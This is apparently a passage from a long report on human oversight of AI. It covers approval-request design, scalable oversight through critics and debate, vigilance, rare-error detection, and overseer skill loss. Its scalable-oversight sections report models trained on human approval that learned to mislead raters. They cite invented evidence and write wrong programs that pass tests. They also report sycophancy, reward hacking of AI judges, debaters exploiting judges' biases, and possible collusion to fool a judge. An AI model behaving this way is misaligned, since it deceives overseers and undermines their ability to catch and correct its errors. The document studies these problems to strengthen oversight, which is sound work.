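Confidence scores are more useful to the person who designs the workflow. Jain and colleagues let the AI decide on the sentences it was confident about and sent the rest to several people, who decided by majority vote. Accuracy rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when those people also saw the evidence. This works only if the scores can be trusted, and a fault that makes the system's answers wrong may leave its confidence high. Schlicker and colleagues still recommend uncertainty indicators, but they also want hospitals and developers to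 monitor the system across many patients, which does not depend on what the system reports about itself.

### Judging first

Cognitive forcing means making the overseer commit to a judgment before seeing the system's answer. It ought to help, because a person who has already written "abnormal" must change their mind to follow a wrong suggestion of "normal". Earlier experiments found that it reduced over-reliance but took more effort.

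Judging first did not help in the heart-sound study. Half of the participants classified each recording first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's, while the others saw the AI's answer from the start. The researchers expected the first group to cope better as the AI got worse. In the last block, the people who judged first got 52.1% right and the others 64.6%. The groups did not differ overall, and with 24 people in each, the gap in the last block is weak evidence that judging first does harm. But the people who judged first did sometimes abandon a correct answer after seeing the AI's.

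A hospital can also use the record of people's first answers, given before they see the AI's, to monitor the AI. Suppose people working alone classify 80% of heart sounds correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Their first answers will differ from the AI's in 26% of cases when the AI is 90% accurate, 44% when it is 60% accurate, 50% when it is 50% accurate, and 80% when it is always wrong. If the AI became less accurate, a hospital that logged first answers would see the disagreement rate rise long before most of its doctors noticed a problem. Judging first may therefore be worth keeping even if it does little for the individual case. It also keeps doctors in practice, but it saves no labour, so a hospital might require it for only a sample of cases.

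### Showing effects instead of commands

Approval requests from AI agents often show the wrong thing. Zhong and colleagues point out that these prompts show commands but not what the commands will do to the user's files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises any code in that file, so even an expert can't tell from the command alone what it will do.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners who use agents at work also cared whether an agent's action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

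The case for showing effects rests mostly on such reports and on common sense, because better displays have not clearly led people to catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected what an agent had produced, but never obtained the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, however many defects they had missed. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands even though the danger was visible.

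Effects have one advantage over explanations, which is that the overseer can often get them from a source other than the agent. A file server can list what a deletion would remove. If a script is too complicated to predict, the organisation can run it on a copy and compare the copy with the original.

### One request, rewritten

Suppose an employee of a small firm asks an agent to remove duplicate invoices from the folder for 2024. After a while this appears:

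> The agent wants to run `python3 tidy.py --apply` to clean up duplicate files. Allow?

The employee learns the name of a script and the agent's own description of its purpose. Here is the same request with the information that a reviewer needs:

| Item | What the request shows |
|---|---|
| Your instruction | Remove duplicate invoices from "Invoices 2024" |
| If you approve | The script deletes 1,312 files: 1,270 in "Invoices 2024" and 42 in "Contracts" |
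| Evidence | 1,264 invoices are identical to a file that stays. 6 share only a name with one. None of the 42 contracts has a copy |
| Undoing it | 9 of the contracts are newer than the last backup, so nobody could restore them |
| Earlier in this task | 12 minutes ago, the agent switched off deletion protection for both folders |
| Known failure | The agent sometimes treats files with the same name as duplicates |
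| Recent reliability | Staff checked 50 of its deletion requests last month, and 4 included files the firm needed |
| Source | The file server produced the file counts, comparisons and backup dates. The agent wrote none of this |
| Choices | Refuse, delete only the 1,264 exact copies, or move everything to a holding folder for 30 days |

The employee can now see that the contracts have nothing to do with the task, and can approve just the useful part. The line about deletion protection is based on *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), which links a pending action to earlier ones because a step that is harmless alone can complete a harmful sequence. Like the prompts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), the request describes the action without recommending an answer.

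Such a request requires somebody to program the comparison and staff to check 50 old requests a month to keep the reliability figure accurate. It also takes longer to read, so the firm should reserve it for actions that it cannot easily undo. It works here because anyone can understand that a contract has no copy. If the agent had asked to replace the firm's encryption software, the employee might still have been unable to judge an equally complete request.

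## Overseeing a system that knows more than the overseer

An employee who can't tell strong encryption from weak couldn't evaluate the new encryption software even if the request showed every line of it. The firm can ask a cryptographer, but if the AI system is better at encryption than any cryptographer the firm could hire, the cryptographer has the same problem.

Scalable oversight means methods that help people judge work they could not judge unaided. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. They reported an encouraging early result, in which people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better at difficult tasks than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it.

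### When checking is easier than producing

Most of these methods rest on the assumption that it is easier to recognise or criticise a correct answer than to produce one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) states this assumption openly.

Finding a mathematical proof may take years, but if its author writes it in a formal language that a proof-checking program can read, the program can confirm that every step follows from the rules. Someone who doesn't understand a single line can then rely on the result, no matter how clever or honest the author was. A person still has to check that the proof is about the right thing. For example, a proof that a program never crashes doesn't show that it protects passwords from theft.

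Suppose an AI system writes a thirty-year plan for a city's water supply. An engineer can check the arithmetic and the price of pipes. But whether the plan works depends on future rainfall, how many people move to the city, and what residents do when water gets more expensive. To check the plan, the engineer has to make much the same forecasts that went into it, so checking it is nearly as hard as writing it. The city won't know whether the plan was good until the pipes have been in the ground for decades, too late to help it decide whether to trust the system's next plan.

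Much critical work can be only partly checked. An engineer can run software and see whether it passes some tests, but the tests cover only the situations somebody thought of.

### Why approval is a poor substitute for correctness

Developers often train language models on human approval, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers. The developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model until its answers get high predicted ratings. An answer's correctness affects its rating only as far as the raters can recognise it.

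Suppose raters approve 80% of right answers, 40% of wrong answers with a weak argument, and 70% of wrong answers with a strong one. A model that is right half of the time and argues weakly when it is wrong gets 60% approval. If it learns to argue well for its wrong answers, its approval rises to 75%, though it is still right only half of the time. To reach 75% only by getting more answers right, it would have to be right 87.5% of the time. Training rewards both changes equally, so a model can learn to argue well for wrong answers without any intention to deceive, and this may be much easier to learn than getting more answers right.

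In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training. They trained small models to answer questions about a long passage and to write short programs. For the questions, they predicted ratings in two ways, from general preferences that users had expressed on a public website and from people's judgments of similar answers. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program judged whether answers from before and after the training were correct.

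| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific ratings | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After training, the models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test a student wrote for them. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the errors they missed. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead of predicted approval, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

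The evaluators had three minutes for a question about a passage of roughly 4,000 words, which is too long to read in that time, and ten minutes for a program. People with more time might have been harder to mislead. The programming result also depends on a stand-in for human approval, since the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests after noticing that people mostly write simple tests. The models were small ones from 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but the incentive remains wherever developers train a model on the approval of people who can't reliably spot its mistakes.

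*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric, weasel words and other misleading language became more common. Models also learn sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

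Sycophancy makes one of an overseer's most natural checks, asking "Are you sure?", unreliable. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this question changed 4% to 11% of answers, though it contains no new information. If a system changes its answer, the overseer may have caught a mistake or may have led the system to abandon a correct answer.

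### An AI critic

A second AI system can help by looking for flaws in the first one's work. A person then only has to check the flaws it reports. If it reports that line 212 of an encryption program uses the same key twice, a cryptographer can look at line 212 instead of reading the whole program.

The method assumes that the critic finds the important flaws and that the person can tell a real flaw from an imaginary one. The employee at the start of this section can't make that distinction, so a critic wouldn't help much without the cryptographer.

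*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten papers and measured how many AI critics found. The best single model caught 71 and the weakest system caught 30. Combined, the general-purpose models caught 91, and all the systems caught 93. Different critics therefore miss partly different errors, which is a good reason to use more than one. But someone also has to read their false criticisms, which a count of planted errors doesn't include.

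People are worse at checking the critic. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the assessments. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. These experts knew the subject, so the study didn't even test oversight of a system that knows more than its overseer.

A planted error may also be easier to find than one that remains after a model is trained on human approval. Wen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that most research on helping evaluators had not tested its methods on subtle, misleading errors.

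### Debate

A critic may be wrong, so it makes sense to let the other side reply. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. If so, the honest debater only has to find one weak point in a false argument, and the judge only has to understand that point.

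Khan and colleagues produced the best-known early evidence on debate. The debaters read a science-fiction story and argued over two possible answers to a question about it. The judges couldn't read the story, but a tool marked quotations that really came from it. The researchers compared how well judges did with a debate, with no help, and with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half of the time.

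| Judges | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% correct | 78% correct | 88% correct |
| AI systems | 48% correct | 54% correct | 76% correct |

The result for people is close to the 89% that readers with the text scored in an earlier study. But Khan and colleagues expect that people with the text would score higher on their questions, because they used only those that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. As the theory of debate predicts, AI judges also reached more accurate verdicts when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate ones when a single adviser was more persuasive.

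But these judges lacked only information, and could have understood the story if they had read it. An overseer of a superior system may be unable to follow the argument. The judges' success also depended heavily on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues accept that without them, a debater could invent a different story and the judge couldn't find out.

Newer studies with human judges are less encouraging. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of the same AI model, and chose again. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the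 debate. A single adviser didn't help (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

Debate corrected some false beliefs, but the judges ended up only a little above the 50% expected by chance. Combining the votes of several judges, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy. Judges who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time. An organisation could accept those verdicts and look for other evidence on the rest, though about one in four of the accepted verdicts would still be wrong.

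A debater can also win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: repeating an early claim to fix it in the judge's mind, arguing fallaciously, using jargon, or going on at length. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Only 30% of the judges could identify which side had used a trick.

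The order of speaking mattered even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, an average of about 52%. An organisation that uses debate should therefore at least show each debate in both orders, using different judges for each order.

Some of this may come from the choice of material. Detective stories are supposed to make an innocent person look guilty, and the researchers picked the innocent suspect whom most readers had accused. They also kept only the manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge in a trial run, and they told the debaters to use the tricks. The study therefore shows that judges are vulnerable, but not how often a trained debater would discover the tricks by itself. One finding suggests a remedy. Judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, against 46% for the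 others who gave reasons. (They may simply have been better judges, so telling people to look at physical evidence might not have the same effect.)

None of these experiments measures what happens as the gap between the judge and the debaters grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate this using AI systems in place of people. They rated each system's general ability on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games in eleven. They estimated that oversight by debate succeeds 51.7% of the time at a gap of 400 points. For three other games, including one where the overseer had to find a fault hidden in a program, their estimates were between 9.4% and 13.5%.

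The estimate for debate is the highest, but it is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half of the time. Random players almost never win the other games. In the same experiments, better judges reached better verdicts, and stronger debaters were no harder to judge. That would be reassuring if it continued, but Engels and colleagues assume that the debaters really oppose each other, and two advanced systems might cooperate to fool the judge.

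Engels and colleagues also considered a chain, in which a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. This narrows the gap between each overseer and the system it oversees, but oversight has to succeed at every link. If each of five links succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 59% of the time.

Debate may be more useful for training a model than for judging its finished work. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained on the approval of a weaker AI judge soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes on mathematics problems. When a critic argued against the model's answers during training, the judge stayed reliable. The critic needed constraints because it otherwise tended to exploit the judge too. All the judges were AI systems, and the researchers could measure success only because a program could check the answers.

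### Splitting the task

An overseer who can't judge a whole piece of work may be able to judge its parts. For the water plan, one person could check the rainfall records, another the cost of the pipes, and a third the population forecast. In a more ambitious version, called recursive reward modelling, AI evaluators do part of the checking, other evaluators supervise them, and humans supervise the evaluators at the top.

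This assumes that the whole is right if every part is right. Suppose one part of the water plan raises prices and another relies on groundwater. Each may be sensible by itself, but if higher prices lead residents to drill their own wells, the groundwater runs out. Somebody has to check how the parts fit together, and that may be the task that was too hard in the first place.

Splitting a plan among reviewers also makes false alarms more likely. If reviewers wrongly object to 1% of correct parts, a flawless plan with 100 parts has a 63% chance of at least one false objection. And a bad part gets through whenever its reviewer misses the error, however careful the other reviewers are.

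Most of the evidence for checking work step by step comes from mathematics and programming, where steps often have a definite right answer, unlike in much open-ended work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) compares step-by-step checking with debate and recursive reward modelling, and concludes that it is too early to rank them for AI agents in real use.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI systems cooperate to reduce a complicated disagreement to a few simple points that a weaker judge can verify. The judge then doesn't have to decide which system argued better, but the method only helps if the systems disagree.

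### When the helper makes the same mistakes

An AI critic, debate opponent or evaluator is useful only if its errors differ from those of the system it helps to judge. If two copies of a model both misclassify an insecure cipher as secure, the copy acting as critic won't object to it. Debate rules can require one copy to argue that the cipher is insecure, but that copy can't point out a flaw it can't find. The overseer then sees a weak argument against the cipher and concludes, reasonably but wrongly, that the cipher is strong.

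Repeating a check doesn't solve this, because, as with several reviewers, repetition helps only if the failures have different causes. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person tests a system's claims in rounds. The guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are, for example, 20% and 10%, a false claim survives one round at most 30% of the time. If failures in different rounds are independent, it survives three rounds at most 2.7% of the time.

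Carro and colleagues saw something similar in panels of seven AI judges who discussed a debate before deciding. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority with the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion helped. The judges in the mixed panels also had different assigned personalities, which may explain some of the improvement. Adding more judges made no reliable difference.

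Using a critic from a different company is therefore sensible, but the two models may still make the same errors, because they may have learned from much of the same text. The test with 100 planted errors doesn't show whether models share errors, since it didn't measure how well they find the mistakes they would make themselves. An organisation can find out by giving both systems cases with known answers and counting the errors they share.

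The city has no known answers to check the system's thirty-year water plan against. It could still ask the system to predict something measurable within a year, such as how much water residents will use after the first price rise. A bad prediction would be a reason to revise the plan before most of the pipes are laid, while a good one would be weak evidence that the system is right about year thirty.

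## Keeping the overseer attentive

Suppose the city goes ahead with its water plan, and every week an engineer compares the system's forecast of water use with the meters. The two agree for three years. Then a forecast is badly wrong, and the engineer accepts it. She may have stopped reading the figures closely. She may have read them closely but blamed a faulty meter, because the forecast had never been wrong before. Or she may have suspected the forecast was wrong but been unable to work out the right figure, because she had not done such a calculation since the system arrived.

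Overseers miss errors for at least three reasons: their attention fades, errors are too rare for them to expect one, or they have lost skill through lack of practice. An organisation that confuses these will choose the wrong remedy, such as giving a rest break to someone who has forgotten how to do the calculation.

### Attention that fades

During the Second World War, British airmen searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching radar screens for small blips. They had extensive training and strong reasons to pay attention, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his clock test (1948), people watched a pointer move around a dial in single steps and reported its rare double steps. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review for the US National Research Council from the early 1990s,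 reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session.

People become worse at detecting rare signals the longer they keep watch. This decline is called the vigilance decrement, and it is different from approval fatigue. In later experiments, the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurred in the first 15.

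Psychologists have disagreed about why people's attention lapses when they keep watch. The older view was that they drift off because watching is dull and gives them too little to do. The other view is that watching is hard work and exhausts them. In one experiment, stress hormones rose during a three-hour watch, as they did during a task designed to overstimulate people. In another, reports of fatigue rose by 120% in 40 minutes. People also tend to rate the mental workload of watching above that of mental arithmetic.

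Those findings suggest that watching isn't restful, but they don't refute underload, because having nothing to do can be stressful. Frustration was a major part of the workload that people reported. Experiments that gave watchers more to do have produced conflicting results. When people monitored three displays at once, their performance began to decline from the first signal. When others monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours, their performance declined little or not at all, though they missed some signals throughout. An organisation that believes in underload would give its overseers more to do, which would make things worse if they are exhausted. A break is safer because it makes sense under either explanation.

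In many studies, people on watch became less willing to report signals over time, so both their hits and their false alarms fell, but they remained just as able to tell signals from non-signals. One explanation is that they expect too many signals at first and gradually learn how rare signals are. The ability to tell them apart seems to decline mainly in demanding tasks, where signals are hard to distinguish, events come quickly, or people must compare each event with a standard they hold in memory. Reviewing the output of a fast AI agent may well have all three features.

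Most overseers also have other work, and they may monitor a system less closely when it has usually worked. This is called automation complacency. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people monitor an automatic system while doing other tasks. For some the system's reliability stayed constant, and for others it varied. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant system were substantially worse at detecting its failures. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently with either system.

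The last result seems to conflict with Mackworth's, perhaps because the failures were easier to see than a double step. The result suggests that complacency depends largely on where people direct their attention. Someone with several things to watch will reasonably look less often at the one that never changes, and will then miss its failure. Giving a bored overseer a second job to keep them awake may therefore replace one cause of missed errors with another.

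### Errors too rare to expect

Even an overseer who looks carefully at every case will miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, a pattern known as the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool in cluttered pictures and reported "disturbingly inaccurate performance" when few of the pictures contained one.

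People can be much worse at spotting rare items than more frequent ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the study behind these figures, each tenfold drop in an item's frequency lowered detection by roughly the same number of percentage points. Part of the gap may be due to unfamiliarity, because players had less practice at recognising the rarest items. This matters little for an overseer, since the rarest kinds of error are unfamiliar too.

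It is tempting to blame carelessness, but some of these misses would occur even if the overseer never tired and weighed all the evidence perfectly. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong. Let *L* be the strength of the evidence against a particular output, meaning how many times likelier that evidence is if the output is wrong than if it is correct. By Bayes' rule, the odds that this output is wrong are

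*L* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

If a miss and a false override are equally costly, the ideal overseer objects when these odds are above 1, which means when

*L* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

When half of the outputs are wrong, the threshold for overriding is a likelihood ratio of 1, so any evidence that points towards an error is enough. When 1% are wrong, the threshold is 99. An overseer who sees evidence 50 times as likely under an error as under a correct output should still accept the output, because it is probably correct. If a miss does harm *M* and a false override does harm *F*, the threshold is multiplied by *F* / *M*.

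To see how this affects detection, suppose that correct and wrong outputs both vary in how suspicious they look. Suspicion follows a bell curve for each kind, but wrong outputs look two standard deviations more suspicious on average.

| Outputs that are wrong | Cost of a miss compared with a false override | Threshold | Errors caught | Correct outputs objected to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 1 | 84% | 16% |
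| 10% | Equal | 9 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | Equal | 99 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 10 times | 9.9 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 99 times | 1 | 84% | 16% |

The overseer's eyesight and alertness are the same in every row. When 1% of outputs are wrong, and missing an error is as bad as objecting to a correct output, the overseer misses 90 of the 100 errors in 10,000 outputs and objects to about 5 correct ones. If they kept the threshold at 1, they would catch 84 errors but object to nearly 1,600 correct outputs.

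Telling such an overseer to concentrate harder would achieve nothing. The organisation could instead make sure they know how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and stop punishing false alarms, since punishment raises *F* for the overseer. It could also give them better evidence. If wrong outputs looked three standard deviations more suspicious than correct ones, instead of two, the ideal overseer would catch 49% of the errors in the third row, up from 10%. The organisation could also send them only the riskier cases, which raises *p*.

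Real people also fall short of the ideal. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) notes that rare targets typically reduce both hits and false alarms, as a higher threshold would, but that people also seem to give up the search sooner when they find nothing. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that many misses were hasty responses. People answered "nothing there" out of habit, and caught the mistake if they had a chance to correct it. A button to undo the last approval is therefore a simple precaution, though it can't help someone who never saw the error.

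### Looking without being ready to act

An overseer can also see the problem and still not respond. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports test-track experiments at Volvo Cars with 106 drivers, 76 of them in the two experiments most relevant here. Each of the 76 spent half an hour at the wheel of a car that seemed to follow another vehicle by itself at up to 70 km/h, while a safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation. The researchers had told the drivers that the system had limits and that they were responsible for stepping in. The car reminded them to watch the road if they looked away too long or too often.

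The vehicle in front then swerved out of the lane, revealing an inflatable car or a garbage bag about three seconds ahead. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues reviewed the videos of these drivers in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021). About a third of those who crashed never had their hands on the wheel in the final seconds, about half never steered, and none braked. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no difference. Nine of the 30 drivers with this rule crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 without it.

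The drivers' expectations mattered more. Afterwards, 46 drivers reported high trust that the car would handle the obstacle, and 26 reported low trust. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group, and 95% of them said they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise.

The drivers answered these questions after the event, so a crash may have affected their answers. They also knew they were in an experiment, and some may have assumed that nobody would let them get hurt. But in a simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people supervising an automated car also began to respond to hazards later than people driving themselves.

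The threshold formula suggests why trust is so dangerous here. An obstacle also looks larger in the seconds before a working car brakes, so the driver can't tell a failure from normal operation until the car should have braked and hasn't. The car also can't warn the driver about an object it hasn't detected. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that the system only assists someone who is still driving.

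### Skill lost through disuse

The best direct evidence that doctors lose skill by working with AI, and the only direct evidence Sánchez found in his search, is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish centres had introduced a tool that marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The study compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Nineteen experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The fall was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the tool's introduction was still associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

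The centres did not choose at random which patients to examine without the tool, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The season or some other change at the centres could also have contributed to the fall in detection, and all of the centres were in one country. Even if the tool did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill, because three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma after years of practice. They may have become used to waiting for the marker, a habit that could disappear within weeks of switching the tool off.

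Patients as a group might still benefit. In two randomised trials, similar tools raised the detection rate by roughly 9 to 14 percentage points while in use. If those gains and the 6-point loss applied at the same hospital, its overall detection rate would rise once doctors used the tool in more than 30% to 40% of examinations. But a hospital that relies on doctors to find what the tool misses needs them to be good at finding adenomas without it, and that ability can decline even while the overall detection rate rises.

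In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that when an agent finds the evidence and compares the alternatives, the person is left only to approve the result and gets less practice in the thinking that approval requires. People who are new to a field may never learn it. As overseers' judgment weakens, they approve more readily.

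Overseer fatigue could create a feedback loop. A tired overseer might approve a confident, easily skimmed summary that an alert one would have questioned. If developers train the agent on such approvals, it learns to write more persuasive summaries, which the overseer then checks even less carefully.

The argument is plausible, but most of its evidence comes from people who used AI to do their work rather than from people who oversaw it. One of the studies found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but they had handed over the writing. Someone who seriously checks an agent's work keeps practising judgment, so the evidence fits a narrower claim, that approving work without checking it degrades the overseer's judgment. To establish the broader claim, researchers would need to measure how well people spot errors before and after months of overseeing agents.

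One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and her co-authors reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, often several steps into a task. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The second point is stronger, because an overseer who has learned the typical mistakes of one version may have to start again with the next. But people might still adapt if they regularly found out which of their approvals had been wrong, and few people get that feedback.

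### Choosing a remedy

Before paying for a remedy, an organisation can look at its overseers' false alarms. If the overseers catch fewer errors and also raise fewer false alarms, they probably now need stronger evidence before they object, and the organisation should look at how rare the errors are and what happens to people who object. If they catch fewer errors while false alarms stay level or rise, they have become worse at telling right from wrong. Testing them without the system at the start of a shift then helps separate tiredness from lost skill, because a rested person who has lost the skill will still do badly.

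**Shorter watches and rotation.** Mackworth's participants did better with shorter watches and with breaks. In a simulation of sentry duty, soldiers became slower to detect targets over three hours, and the researchers recommended limiting such duty to an hour or less. Since most of the decline in laboratory watches comes within the first 35 minutes, changing over every half hour would be better where detection matters most. Rotation does not make up for lost sleep. In a simulated radar task, detection fell from 100% after 6 hours without sleep to 70% after 66 hours.

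However, each change of overseer can reduce situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in early to acquire it. If a new overseer has to spend 15 minutes alongside the old one, every half-hour watch takes 45 minutes of work. The loss hardly matters for a radiologist, who starts afresh with each scan, but it matters a great deal for someone following an agent through a day-long task. In that case, it may be better to stop the agent at a natural break than to change overseers partway through.

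**Training.** In one experiment, people who had practised a detection task over several hundred trials, until it became almost automatic, showed no vigilance decrement. Such practice may help when the signal always looks much the same, like a radar blip. An agent's mistakes vary too much to spot automatically, so practice will probably help overseers of agents less.

**Unaided practice.** Practising without a tool's help keeps people able to recognise an error, though it doesn't make them look for one. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand now and then to maintain their skills, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, and Bainbridge recommended essentially the same for process plants. In medicine, practising this way on patients can harm them. If the tool raises detection by 9 to 14 percentage points, doctors who examine 100 patients without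 it will miss adenomas in 9 to 14 whom they could have helped. A hospital can avoid most of this harm by having doctors practise on recorded examinations with known results, which also shows them what they missed. Moving staff between assisted and unassisted versions of a task, as Mitchell and her co-authors suggest, would also provide some rest, but only where working unassisted is safe.

A **seeded error** is a known mistake that the organisation plants among real cases. Seeded errors let the organisation measure how many errors an overseer catches, and they also make errors less rare. Suppose 1,000 outputs include 10 errors, and the organisation adds 100 more wrong outputs. Now 10% are wrong, and the threshold falls from 99 to 9 if the overseer takes a missed plant as seriously as a missed real error. With the figures in the table, the overseer would catch between four and five of the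 10 real errors instead of one. They would also wrongly object to about 18 correct outputs instead of fewer than one, and have 10% more to review. Leaving aside the time spent on the extra reviewing, this is worthwhile if a miss does at least five times as much harm as a false override.

Planted errors have to resemble the errors the organisation fears. In laboratory searches, planting known targets and telling people afterwards whether they had found them reduced misses, but mainly for the kind of target planted. An overseer who gets used to finding planted spelling mistakes may become no better at finding a wrong dose. Before anyone acts on a case, someone must also remove any planted errors the overseer missed. Where planting errors among real cases is too risky, starting the overseer's training with many errors can still help, because people who see frequent signals at first detect more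 when signals become rare.

**Monitoring the overseer.** Cameras can check where an overseer is looking, and Volvo's reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road but did not prevent the crashes. In the last two seconds, nearly all the drivers who crashed would have met a rule that only required them to look ahead. A record of the whole drive is more informative. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) identified three patterns of behaviour before the obstacle appeared that were associated with crashing. Pipkorn and colleagues describe them as looking at the road too little, staring at its centre, and responding slowly to reminders. The first was the most common, found in 70% of the drivers who crashed. An employer could use a record of these patterns to see who needs a break before anything goes wrong, though the patterns come from a few dozen drivers on one track.

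For someone who reviews an agent's work, the equivalent is to record how long each review takes and whether the reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and her co-authors recommend this, but warn that it is workplace surveillance and that employers may reuse the data to rate performance. The figures also become less useful once reviewers know about them, because a reviewer who is being timed can leave a file open without reading it.

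## Watching the surroundings: pedestrians and other road users

Recording where overseers look is useful only if they are looking in the right place. For example, a driver who watches only the road ahead won't see a child behind the car.

The surroundings of a system are the people, places and computer systems that it can affect although they are no part of its task. A bystander is a person whom the system can harm although they neither use it nor oversee it. To find out whether anyone is watching the surroundings, a designer can start with three questions:

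- Who and what can the system reach beyond its task?
- What sensor or person reports on each of them?
- Who can stop the system when a report comes in?

Suppose a company wants robots to deliver parcels along pavements, while one employee in an office watches twenty of them on a screen. Part of its answer might look like this:

| Within the robot's reach | What reports on them | Who or what can stop the robot |
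|---|---|---|
| An adult walking towards it | The front camera | The robot's own brakes |
| A toddler behind it when it reverses | Nothing | Nobody |
| A wheelchair user whose way it blocks | The wheelchair user, by calling the number on its side | The employee, if somebody answers the phone |

Even a fully attentive employee can't help the toddler, because the screen doesn't show what is behind the robot. The company has to fit a rear sensor or stop the robot from reversing.

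### Why bystanders are easily left out

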